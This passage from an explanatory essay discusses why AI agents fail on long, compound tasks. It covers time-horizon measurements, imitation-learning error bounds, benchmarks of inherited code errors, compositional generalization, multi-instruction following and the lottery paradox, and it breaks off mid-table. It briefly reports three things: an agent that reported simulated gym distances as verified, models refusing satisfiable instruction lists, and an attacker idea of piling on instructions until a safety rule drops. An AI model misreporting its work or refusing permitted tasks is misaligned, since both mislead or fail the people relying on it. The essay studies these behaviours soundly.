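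METR's tasks differ a great deal. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If a task has a constant hazard rate, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four should therefore be four times shorter than for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits seemed to show. Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard rate for most frontier models, but not when they use only the tasks in METR's newer data for which humans were actually timed.

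All these readings assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same kind. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, running Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 100 problems. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at greater lengths. These tasks are artificial and involve no tools, so METR's tasks may behave differently. But if long tasks are harder from the start, success rates at the end of tasks can't show how the hazard rate changes within them.

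Treating human minutes as steps is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

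The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

The test also has too few hard tasks to measure the latest models well. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January but acknowledged that few of them were beyond the newest models, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

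### A baseline, not a law or a lower bound

There is no accepted formula to replace pⁿ. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. pⁿ remains useful because anyone can calculate it before the full run and then see how far off it was.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can greatly underestimate or overestimate success on the whole task. The chains in APIFlow-Bench succeeded much more often than the product predicted. But in one experiment with Zhao's 48-step task, Qwen3-8B completed all 48 steps about 60 percentage points less often than squaring its success rates on the first 24 would predict. Testing the two halves separately from correct starting values would not have revealed this shortfall, because when Zhao posed the last 24 steps as their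 own task, the model made about as few errors on them as on the first 24 steps of a short task.

A developer who treats the product of the per-step success rates as a worst case therefore takes a risk. Even the lower Boole–Fréchet bound, which allows for any dependence between errors, holds only if the agent fails no more often at each step of the full run than it did in the separate tests.

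## Why does a step passed from a clean start fail in the middle of a run?

An agent can fail a step more often in a full run than in an isolated test because its own actions produce each new situation in the run, whereas the test's writer chooses the situations in advance. The refund agent, for instance, caused the problem it met at request 31 by writing a false note at request 7.

Statisticians call a mismatch between test and use a distribution shift. Here the shift depends on how good the agent is, because the more often it errs, the sooner it leaves situations like those in the test. The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program, called the learner, is trained on recordings of an expert doing a task. Recordings of a good driver show plenty of steering in the middle of the lane but hardly any with two wheels on the grass.

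### What one error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty for a learner's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each step that goes wrong adds a penalty of 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. In situations from the expert's runs, the learner errs at step t with probability eₜ, and these probabilities average ε over all T steps.

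Until its first error, the learner is in the situations the expert would have been in. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that it may never get back on track, in which case it loses step t and everything after it, or T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

expected loss ≤ e₁T + e₂(T − 1) + … + e_T ≤ T(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = εT²

The last equality holds because T rates that average ε add up to εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 25, which is half the steps.

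A learner can do this badly. Suppose it gets the first step wrong half the time but makes no errors in the expert's later situations. Its average error rate over the 50 steps is 1%, but in half of its runs it goes wrong at once and may lose all 50 steps, which would make the average loss 25. If the errors are instead spread evenly, at 1% per step, and the learner never recovers, it loses about 11 steps on average, still roughly twenty times the half an error per run you would expect from its test score.

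The bound is much lower if the 1% describes the learner's performance in the situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove this by handing control to the expert at different points. Compare a run in which the expert takes over after step t with one in which the expert takes over just before it. The two differ only in who acts at step t. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. The difference is then at most u times the learner's error rate at that step, and adding up all T differences gives

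expected loss ≤ uεT

If a wrong action costs only the step itself, u is 1 and the bound is 0.5 instead of 25.

To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data and retrain. They call this method DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". The 0.5 depends on training getting the error rate down to 1% in these situations too, which may be harder because they include situations created by the learner's own mistakes. It also depends on an expert being able to recover quickly from a wrong action. If one wrong action can ruin all 50 steps whatever anyone does next, u is 50 and the bound is 25 again. For example, u is small for a misworded draft but may be large for a payment to the wrong account.

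Both theorems are about training, but the same arithmetic applies to testing. A 1% error rate supports very different predictions depending on where the testers got the situations they used.

The squared term matters only when errors after the first can add to the loss. If only a flawless run counts as success, later errors do no further harm, and the chance of failure is at most εT, or 50%, even when the 1% error rate was measured in the expert's situations. This is the union bound again, and it still holds because the situations shift only after an error. But the argument requires test situations that match a flawless run, including its history, and a single right action at each step. In practice there are many acceptable ways to write a note or repair a program, and each gives the next step a slightly different starting point.

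### When the squared bound is too pessimistic

For years the squared term seemed to be a basic weakness of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. They studied the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text. For n recorded runs, the learner's shortfall is at most about

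R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length T does not appear in this formula. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, not its square. If the whole run earns at most 1, length makes no difference.

The older analysis counted disagreements between learner and expert per step, while the proof uses the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, since they are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the proof needs no correction for the shift in situations when the learner takes control. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, and someone who knows only that a learner errs on 1% of the expert's steps cannot rule out a loss of 25. Foster and colleagues proved that training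 on complete runs can reduce the chance of any disagreement faster than people had thought.

Their result has conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the squared term returns.
- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert who sometimes chooses at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless a single action can make only a limited difference.

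In experiments by Foster and colleagues, learners imitated a simulated walker and an Atari player about equally well at every run length. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, learners did worse on longer sequences, which the researchers attribute to the expert behaving in more complex ways on those sequences.

The first condition is the doubtful one for language models, since no setting of a model's parameters is likely to match the people who wrote its training text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that when this condition fails, the factor by which a trained model falls short of the best policy it could have represented must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, for any next-token training objective. Other methods can avoid this growth in principle, but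 may need far more computation. For robots, errors can grow exponentially with length when the actions are continuous quantities such as forces, even in a physically stable system, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025).

The theory therefore allows anything from no effect of length to a very large one, and only experiments can show where language models fall.

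### Errors in the transcript

Sinha and colleagues used the running-total task from the previous section to separate the effect of a model's own errors from the effect of a long transcript. They replaced the model's answers on earlier turns with invented ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and always scored turn 100. They counted that turn as correct if the model correctly updated the total from turn 99, even if that total was wrong.

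Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning first were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when the history contained no errors. Only length can explain that drop, which was smaller in bigger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But when the researchers added errors to the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further in models of every size, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to continue text in the likeliest way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

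Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success rather than a plausible continuation. They also suggest that earlier turns may have less influence because the harness removes the reasoning from them. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting a model to reason step by step or check its work did not remove the effect, but deleting old turns helped.

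The results come from a synthetic task and 2025 models, and most agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this narrow form is less worrying than it was. But the task also made the past easy to ignore, because the prompts still contained every word and its value. If an agent has put a mistake into a database or a program, the mistake remains there even if the agent ignores its earlier steps.

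### Errors in the code

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested agents on lasting errors of this kind. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, 97 of them three bugs long. The bugs in a chain involve overlapping code, and the agent gets them in the order they arose. Seven models attempted each chain in three ways. In the first, the agent started work on each bug with the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in place. In the second, it continued from its own earlier code but with a fresh conversation. In the third, it kept both its code and the transcript.

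From a correct repository, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs. From their own, they fixed 36.5%, or 36.9% with the transcript. All 21 pairings of a model with a way of managing its context did worse from their own code. The rates by position, averaged here over the seven models, show where the loss occurs:

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repository | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
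| Agent's own repository | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| Agent's own repository and transcript | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

On the first bug, the starting points are identical and the results are within about half a point of each other. Agents that start from a correct repository fix more of the later bugs, so those bugs are not harder in themselves.

With the simplest way of managing context, the agents that Jin and colleagues tested failed to fix 663 later bugs when working from their own code. They had fixed 318 of these, or 48%, when starting from a correct repository. Some of the 318 may be due to chance, because an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. In one chain, the agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug, and a later fix to two of them failed all eight of its tests. Omissions were much more common, outnumbering excessive edits by about nine to one where Jin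 and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file. In another chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report. Its next fix was correct, but a test failed because the surrounding code was incomplete.

The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% is in effect a product baseline, although Jin and colleagues do not use it this way, because it counts the chains in which separate attempts at all the bugs succeeded. The horizon residual is then ln(20.0/17.0), only about 0.16. The clean-start results would have given a fairly good forecast to a company that needed every bug in a batch fixed, but a company paying per bug would have expected 59 fixes in a hundred and got 37.

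The two results are consistent because most of the lost fixes are in chains the agent would not have completed anyway. The averages imply that an agent working from its own code fixes the third bug less than 8% of the time if it has missed either of the first two. When started from a correct repository, agents that had missed one of the first two still fixed the third at least 56% of the time. Ross and Bagnell's argument predicts this pattern, with little change before the first error and a great deal after it.

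Grading may exaggerate the contrast. An agent gets credit for fixing a bug only if the tests that should already pass still do. Those can include tests for earlier bugs that the project's developers had already fixed. An agent that failed to fix the first bug could therefore get no credit for a perfect fix to the second, because the first bug's tests still fail. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that some later tests depend on details that no earlier bug report mentioned. They also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from a correct repository. The chains therefore suit a study of inherited code, but they are not a random sample of maintenance work.

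In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap on bigger tasks. They divided stretches of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes such as a new feature. When agents started each milestone from the project's real code, they scored over 80%. When they built on their own earlier code instead, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

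Each of these scores combines recall, the share of the required new tests that the agent's code passes, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass, so it is not a success rate. The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 and breaks 50 of the old ones, fewer than 1% of them, scores about 42%. One early mistake can lower the score on many later milestones if nobody repairs it. No agent passed every test on more than 13.4% of milestones in continuous work.

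Recall and precision also changed differently over the runs. The agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision leveled off because they did not keep the old features working. Their ability to do the next task seems to have held up better than the code they were working on. A test that starts each task from sound code will mostly measure that ability.

SWE-Milestone measures inherited damage less cleanly than ChainSWE does. Its continuous runs change both the code and the conversation, while Jin and colleagues varied them separately and found that the conversation made little difference. SWE-Milestone also lacks a product baseline, which Peng and colleagues would build by combining the separate scores along the milestones' dependency graph. The projects are well known, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. Newer models have since replaced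 those in both studies, and the gaps may now be smaller.

### Where the errors enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median position of this fault was 18% of the way through, which in a ten-step run is the second step. The failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. The most common first fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%).

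In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human annotators would agree, but they compared the origins Claude identified with the decisive mistakes that people had marked in the same 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, and Claude chose an earlier step in 42%. The definitions explain some of the difference, since the earliest fault will often precede the decisive one. The sample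 is also odd in that, in about half of the 29 longest-format runs, from a system called Magentic-One, the harness supplied the final answer after a content filter had stopped the agents.

Because the study includes only failures, it cannot show how dangerous an early error is. Agents may make just as many early errors in successful runs and then correct them. The 72% has the same limitation, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Measuring how often agents overlook such evidence would require annotating successful runs too.

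Not every failure late in a run results from an earlier mistake. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks that they lengthened in controlled steps, and used a language model to sort the failures. The model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a trial set of 40 runs. As the tasks grew longer, poor planning and forgotten constraints became the dominant failures. For example, a refund agent may handle 39 requests correctly and then forget the $200 limit on request 40.

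## Does skill at separate tasks carry over to doing them together?

An agent may do worse at two familiar tasks when it has to do them together, even if it has made no earlier mistakes. The ability to handle new combinations of elements one can already handle separately is called compositional generalization. Long before anyone built agents, researchers doubted that neural networks had this ability.

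In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted two accounts of the mind. In the classical account, thoughts consist of symbols that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. Connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, had no such symbols. The dispute was about systematicity, which *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* describes roughly as the idea that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbols that can be rearranged would explain this, but a network that learned the two thoughts separately might have only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could support such combinations only by implementing a system of symbols.

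Isolated tests would be much more informative if AI systems were perfectly systematic. Someone who had confirmed that a system understood the words and the rules could then count on it to understand sentences built from them.

### New commands from familiar words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this question in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs simple commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and turn left" is paired with JUMP JUMP LTURN. They trained recurrent networks, which were then a standard design for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested the networks on the rest.

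When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks were almost perfect. They did very badly on two other splits. In one, the test commands required longer sequences of actions than the training commands did. In the other, the training commands included "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" only by itself. The networks couldn't combine "jump" with other words the way a person who learns the verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice".

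*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni also had doubts about the test's design, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), they helped test new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably better on these, but still did not seem to have learned the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported substantially better results from a network that handled syntax and meaning separately.

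Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared two training methods on SCAN and three similar benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete answers and gets a reward based on how good each one is. On SCAN's longer sequences, adding reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 11.9% to 23.4% and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 18.4% to 22.7%. Gains on the other tests were about one to six points.

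The gain was mainly in the models' first answers. When Fu and Liu counted any right answer among many attempts as a success, the fine-tuned models did about as well. So these models could often produce the right combination already, and reinforcement learning made it their most likely answer. Both models still failed on more than three quarters of the longer sequences.

The experiment used small models and artificial commands. It would be hard to repeat on a commercial model, because the model's training text probably contains "jump" in every combination an experimenter could think of. Researchers have instead checked whether a model knows each part, and then whether it can combine them.

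### Knowing both steps but missing the answer

Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" in 2022, after asking GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that took two steps to answer. For the book *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, call it x, the first step f gives the author, John Boyne, and the second step g gives the author's birth year, 1971. The gap is the share of cases in which the model gets the combined question wrong, out of those in which it gets both steps right separately:

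gap = P(x → g(f(x)) wrong, given that x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) are both right)

A model that always answered the combined question by taking the same two steps would have a gap of zero.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, retested the idea on newer models and 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic and translating the opposite of a word. The gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. They compared a wider set of models on four of the tasks:

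| Comparison | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The models without reasoning had to go from the title to the year without writing down the author's name. A reasoning model can write "John Boyne" first. The name then becomes part of its input, and the model only has to answer a question it can already answer when asked separately. This probably explains much of o4-mini's advantage, but Khandelwal and Pavlick note that the causes are hard to establish for a proprietary model, and that both OpenAI models can use external tools.

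A model that answers a combined question without writing out its steps doesn't always go through the intermediate step internally. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal state of Llama 3 3B layer by layer. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the translation. When it went from a film to the director's birth year, the director's name could not be detected, even when the answer was right. Whether the intermediate step appeared was only weakly related to accuracy. A model may therefore answer a combined question without using the two skills that a tester checked, which makes those checks less relevant.

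Another possible reason for the gap is that a model may not recognize what it has to combine. In the main experiments, the prompt gave ten examples without describing the task, and a list of book titles with years could suggest publication dates. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, studied this difficulty in open models, many of them now old. One symbol stood for replacing two words with their opposites and another for swapping them, so "Rich Humble" with both symbols should become "Proud Poor". More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the two simple tasks made performance worse, because the models often performed only one of them. Writing out the intermediate steps in the examples did not reliably help, because the models sometimes matched a skill to the wrong step.

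### Ten solved questions in one prompt

Another difficulty is that a model reasoning in writing tends to write less about each task when it has several. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested eight models, each on questions it had solved in three attempts out of three when given them one at a time. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions, unchanged, into one prompt and graded each answer separately.

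A few questions will qualify by luck, since a model that solves a question 80% of the time has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row. Li and colleagues therefore measured single-question accuracy again in fresh runs, so that this luck would not exaggerate the later drop.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all eight models did worse when given several questions at once. Claude Opus 5, the only frontier model, scored about 7 percentage points lower with ten questions at once. Most responses used less than a quarter of the text the models could handle, so the models had not run out of room.

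The questions were independent, with no answer serving as an input to another, so the loss doesn't show an inability to combine answers. Accumulated errors alone don't explain it either, because they would have left the accuracy on each question unchanged. If a model solves each of ten questions almost every time when asked separately but 93% of the time when asked together, it will get all ten right in only about 48% of prompts, assuming independent errors. The product baseline from the isolated tests would have been close to 100%.

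Li and colleagues attribute the loss to a shrinking budget of reasoning. In the open models, whose reasoning they could read, they counted the tokens that a model spent on each question. If Tᵢ(k) is the number it spends on question i in a prompt with k questions, then approximately

Tᵢ(k) / Tᵢ(1) = kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54, close to the −0.5 of an inverse square root. At that value, each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The model therefore writes only about 2.9 times as much for ten questions as for one, though nobody had asked it to write less.

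Long and short solutions shrank by about the same proportion, but more of the reasoning in the long ones was necessary. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on one question when 200 would do, and 8,000 on another that needs 5,000. If both solutions shrink to 29% of their original length, the model still has enough tokens for the first question, with 290, but fails the second, with about 2,300. Testing the questions separately doesn't reveal this difference, because the model passes both every time. In the experiments, failures were concentrated among questions that took long reasoning when posed alone.

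The same account explains why combining easy questions hurt performance little or not at all, as with one-word factual questions and those in StrategyQA, which need a few commonsense inferences. Most models even did slightly better on these when given six at once, perhaps because they overthink such questions when given one at a time.

To test whether shorter reasoning explains the loss, Li and colleagues posed single questions and cut the reasoning off at the length it had reached when the questions were grouped. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, and further than it had in the group. Shorter reasoning is therefore a plausible explanation, but the test doesn't prove that it accounts for the whole loss, because cutting a solution off is different from planning a short one. Li and colleagues don't yet know why the models shorten their reasoning.

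A given model tended to fail the same questions whatever the size of the group, with a correlation of 0.81 between group sizes. The correlation between models was only 0.24. A developer can therefore find out which tasks tend to fail in groups for its current model, but should expect a different set after changing models.

The size of the effect also varies. Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points on random groups of six drawn from all GPQA-Diamond questions, including those it doesn't reliably solve. These groups were smaller, and accuracy can rise as well as fall on questions a model sometimes gets wrong. Qwen3.8 27B, a newer open model, had a median exponent of −0.15, so it kept about 71% of its reasoning per question at ten questions. Training seems to matter too. Three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final version, after reinforcement learning,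 lost less accuracy from doing so.

### Following a whole list of instructions

Sometimes the combined tasks are instructions for a single response, which fails if it breaks any of them. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as avoiding certain words or using exactly two bullet points. Simple programs checked whether each response complied.

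The table below shows how often five of the models followed all ten instructions, next to two versions of the product baseline. Both versions raise the model's average success rate per instruction to the tenth power, but one uses its rate on single instructions and the other uses its rate on instructions in a list of ten.

| Model | Predicted from single instructions | Predicted from rates within the list | Measured |
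|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully, multiplying the success rates of the particular instructions in each list. For lists of ten, they first used the rate at which models followed each instruction when it was given alone. The product missed the measured rate of following all ten by 34 percentage points on average. When they used the rates for the same instructions given together, the product missed by only 2 points. The assumption of independence was therefore good enough here, and the error came from using rates measured in isolation. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone, but 85% when given ten at once.

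A single pair of instructions can also cause many of the failures. In a companion test on writing code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five other rules. One of the five was to include the MIT License notice, a standard legal text with long paragraphs that exceed the limit if pasted without added line breaks. If that is the cause, the model could follow both instructions separately but didn't apply the line limit to the license text.

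Harada and colleagues were right to grade the responses with programs rather than with GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o to judge responses to prompts with ten instructions, it passed 66% of them, although only 21% followed all ten.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 newer models on up to 12 instructions at once, drawn from 36 kinds. The models followed a single instruction 71% of the time. When given eight, they followed each one 41% of the time on average and all eight only 5.7% of the time. This matches the product baseline (0.71 to the eighth power, or about 6%) only by coincidence, since the models followed each instruction far less often in a list of eight than alone. Using the rate within the list instead gives 0.41 to the eighth power, or less than 0.1%. That product is too low because the averages mix strong models with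 weak ones and easy instructions with hard ones.

Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs. The main exceptions were instructions that depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that counts sentences. This agrees with the earlier study, but the correlations are medians across models and can hide large differences between them. Across all list lengths, Llama 3.1 405B followed 46% of individual instructions but only 12% of whole lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42% of instructions and 39% of whole lists, so its failures must have clustered on the same lists. Refusals produce such clusters because each one breaks most of the instructions on a list at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the satisfiable lists they failed.

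GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, and its success rate on whole lists fell below 50% at seven instructions. Twelve of the models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Newer models have since appeared, and Vasileva's rules, such as making each sentence longer than the last, are stranger than most rules people use in practice.

Asking the models for a plan first made no consistent difference. A round of self-correction or five separate attempts let them manage one or two more instructions. The five attempts brought only about two fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have, because the models kept repeating the same failures. Raising the output token limit alone moved the point at which DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% from three instructions to five, which fits the shrinking budget that Li and colleagues found.

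For safety, it matters which instructions the model drops. Vasileva suggests that an attacker could add instructions until the model drops a safety rule, though the experiments did not test this.

### Harnesses that restore the clean start

If a model does worse because tasks share a prompt, the harness can separate them. Li and colleagues suggest that agents hand steps requiring long reasoning to subagents, which are copies of a model that start with an empty context. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied such harnesses in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026). An ordinary harness shows the model the full history of the run at every step. In their recursive harness, long material is stored outside the prompt, and the model writes a program that sends small pieces to other copies of itself and assembles their answers. Each copy then sees a familiar kind of problem,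 even if the whole task is new.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short tasks only and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, performance on the long tasks rose almost in step with performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the model also improved on the short tasks, but much less of the gain carried over to the long ones. The networks tested on SCAN failed at this kind of generalization to greater length, and here much of it came from the harness. The training also carried over to new subjects, such as from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematical problems.

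The benefit was smaller when the new tasks had a different structure. On eight harder benchmarks, the same kind of training raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, the stronger of two models, from 46.1 to only 48.5. Zhang and colleagues got it to 58.5 by training the model on synthetic tasks designed to teach suitable ways of dividing up the work. The resulting model, RLM-27B, is strong evidence that training can improve how a model combines its skills, but someone first had to work out which divisions suited the benchmarks.

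They also tested combination directly, by chaining four tasks so that each correct answer unlocked the next. They drew the tasks from a set of 87 that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time separately, so multiplying the success rates for four tasks gives a baseline of about 90%. The model completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks in one growing transcript. Giving it a hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself lowered the rate to 47.2%, whereas further training to do this raised the rate to 77.5%.

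The 90% is only a rough benchmark. Zhang and colleagues chose the 87 tasks partly because RLM-27B had done well on them, so 97.5% is probably a little too high. But the chains allowed two attempts at each task, which should have made them easier. The improvement from 55.2% to 77.5% doesn't depend on the baseline, and suggests that much of the original shortfall came from keeping the tasks together.

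A harness like this makes real use resemble the isolated test, so the test's results are more relevant. It works best when the tasks depend little on each other. If the refund shop gave every request to a fresh copy of its agent, a difficult exception would no longer compete for attention with forty-nine other requests. But no copy would see that the same customer had sent all fifty.

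## Can answers that are each reasonable add up to an unreasonable whole?

When fifty fresh copies of the refund agent each approve one $190 request from the same customer, no single approval is a mistake. Philosophers and economists described similar cases in beliefs, votes and choices long before anyone tested language models, and worked out which assumptions produce them.

### The lottery and the preface

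The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Three principles look harmless:

- It is reasonable to believe anything whose probability is above some high threshold, say 99%.
- If it is reasonable to believe each of two things, it is reasonable to believe both together. Philosophers call this closure under conjunction.
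- It is never reasonable to believe a contradiction.

Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so by the threshold principle it is reasonable to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. By closure, it is then reasonable to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But you also know that one will win, which contradicts that belief. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold short of certainty leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery.

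In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, a careful author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also admits in the preface that the book surely contains some errors, which is reasonable because most long books do. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet the author has no good reason to drop any particular one. The paradox does not depend on numbers, but if the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is about 95%.

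Kyburg's own reply was to give up closure, which lets the author believe each statement without believing the whole book. The drawback is that deductive arguments work by combining premises, and "your beliefs contradict each other" is normally a good objection. The union bound limits the problem for short arguments, since two premises that are each 99% probable make their conclusion at least 98% probable, but it gives no guarantee for three hundred such premises.

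Other philosophers reject the threshold and hold that high probability is not enough for belief. Ordinary behavior gives this view some support, since people who buy lottery tickets don't throw them away before the draw. John Pollock argued that the reasons for belief defeat one another. Any reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose applies equally well to each of the other tickets, and those beliefs can't all be true, so none is justified.

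That reply is less convincing for the preface paradox. The author has separate evidence for each statement, such as a document or a calculation. If the likelihood of an error somewhere in the book made all of these beliefs unjustified, hardly anyone with many beliefs would be justified in holding any of them.

One can also drop all-or-nothing belief and speak only of probabilities. The author then gives 99% to each statement and 95% to there being at least one error, and these numbers are consistent. This seems the best way out for anyone who tests AI systems, because keeping the numbers avoids the mistake of calling a judgment "reliable" once it passes 99% of its tests and then calling any chain of reliable judgments reliable. A developer who does this has accepted both the threshold and closure.

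### Votes that contradict each other

Reasonable judges can also reach an unreasonable verdict together. Suppose the shop asks three AI reviewers about a late claim. Its policy is to give a refund exactly when the product is faulty and the warranty covers it.

| | Is it faulty? | Does the warranty cover it? | Is a refund due? |
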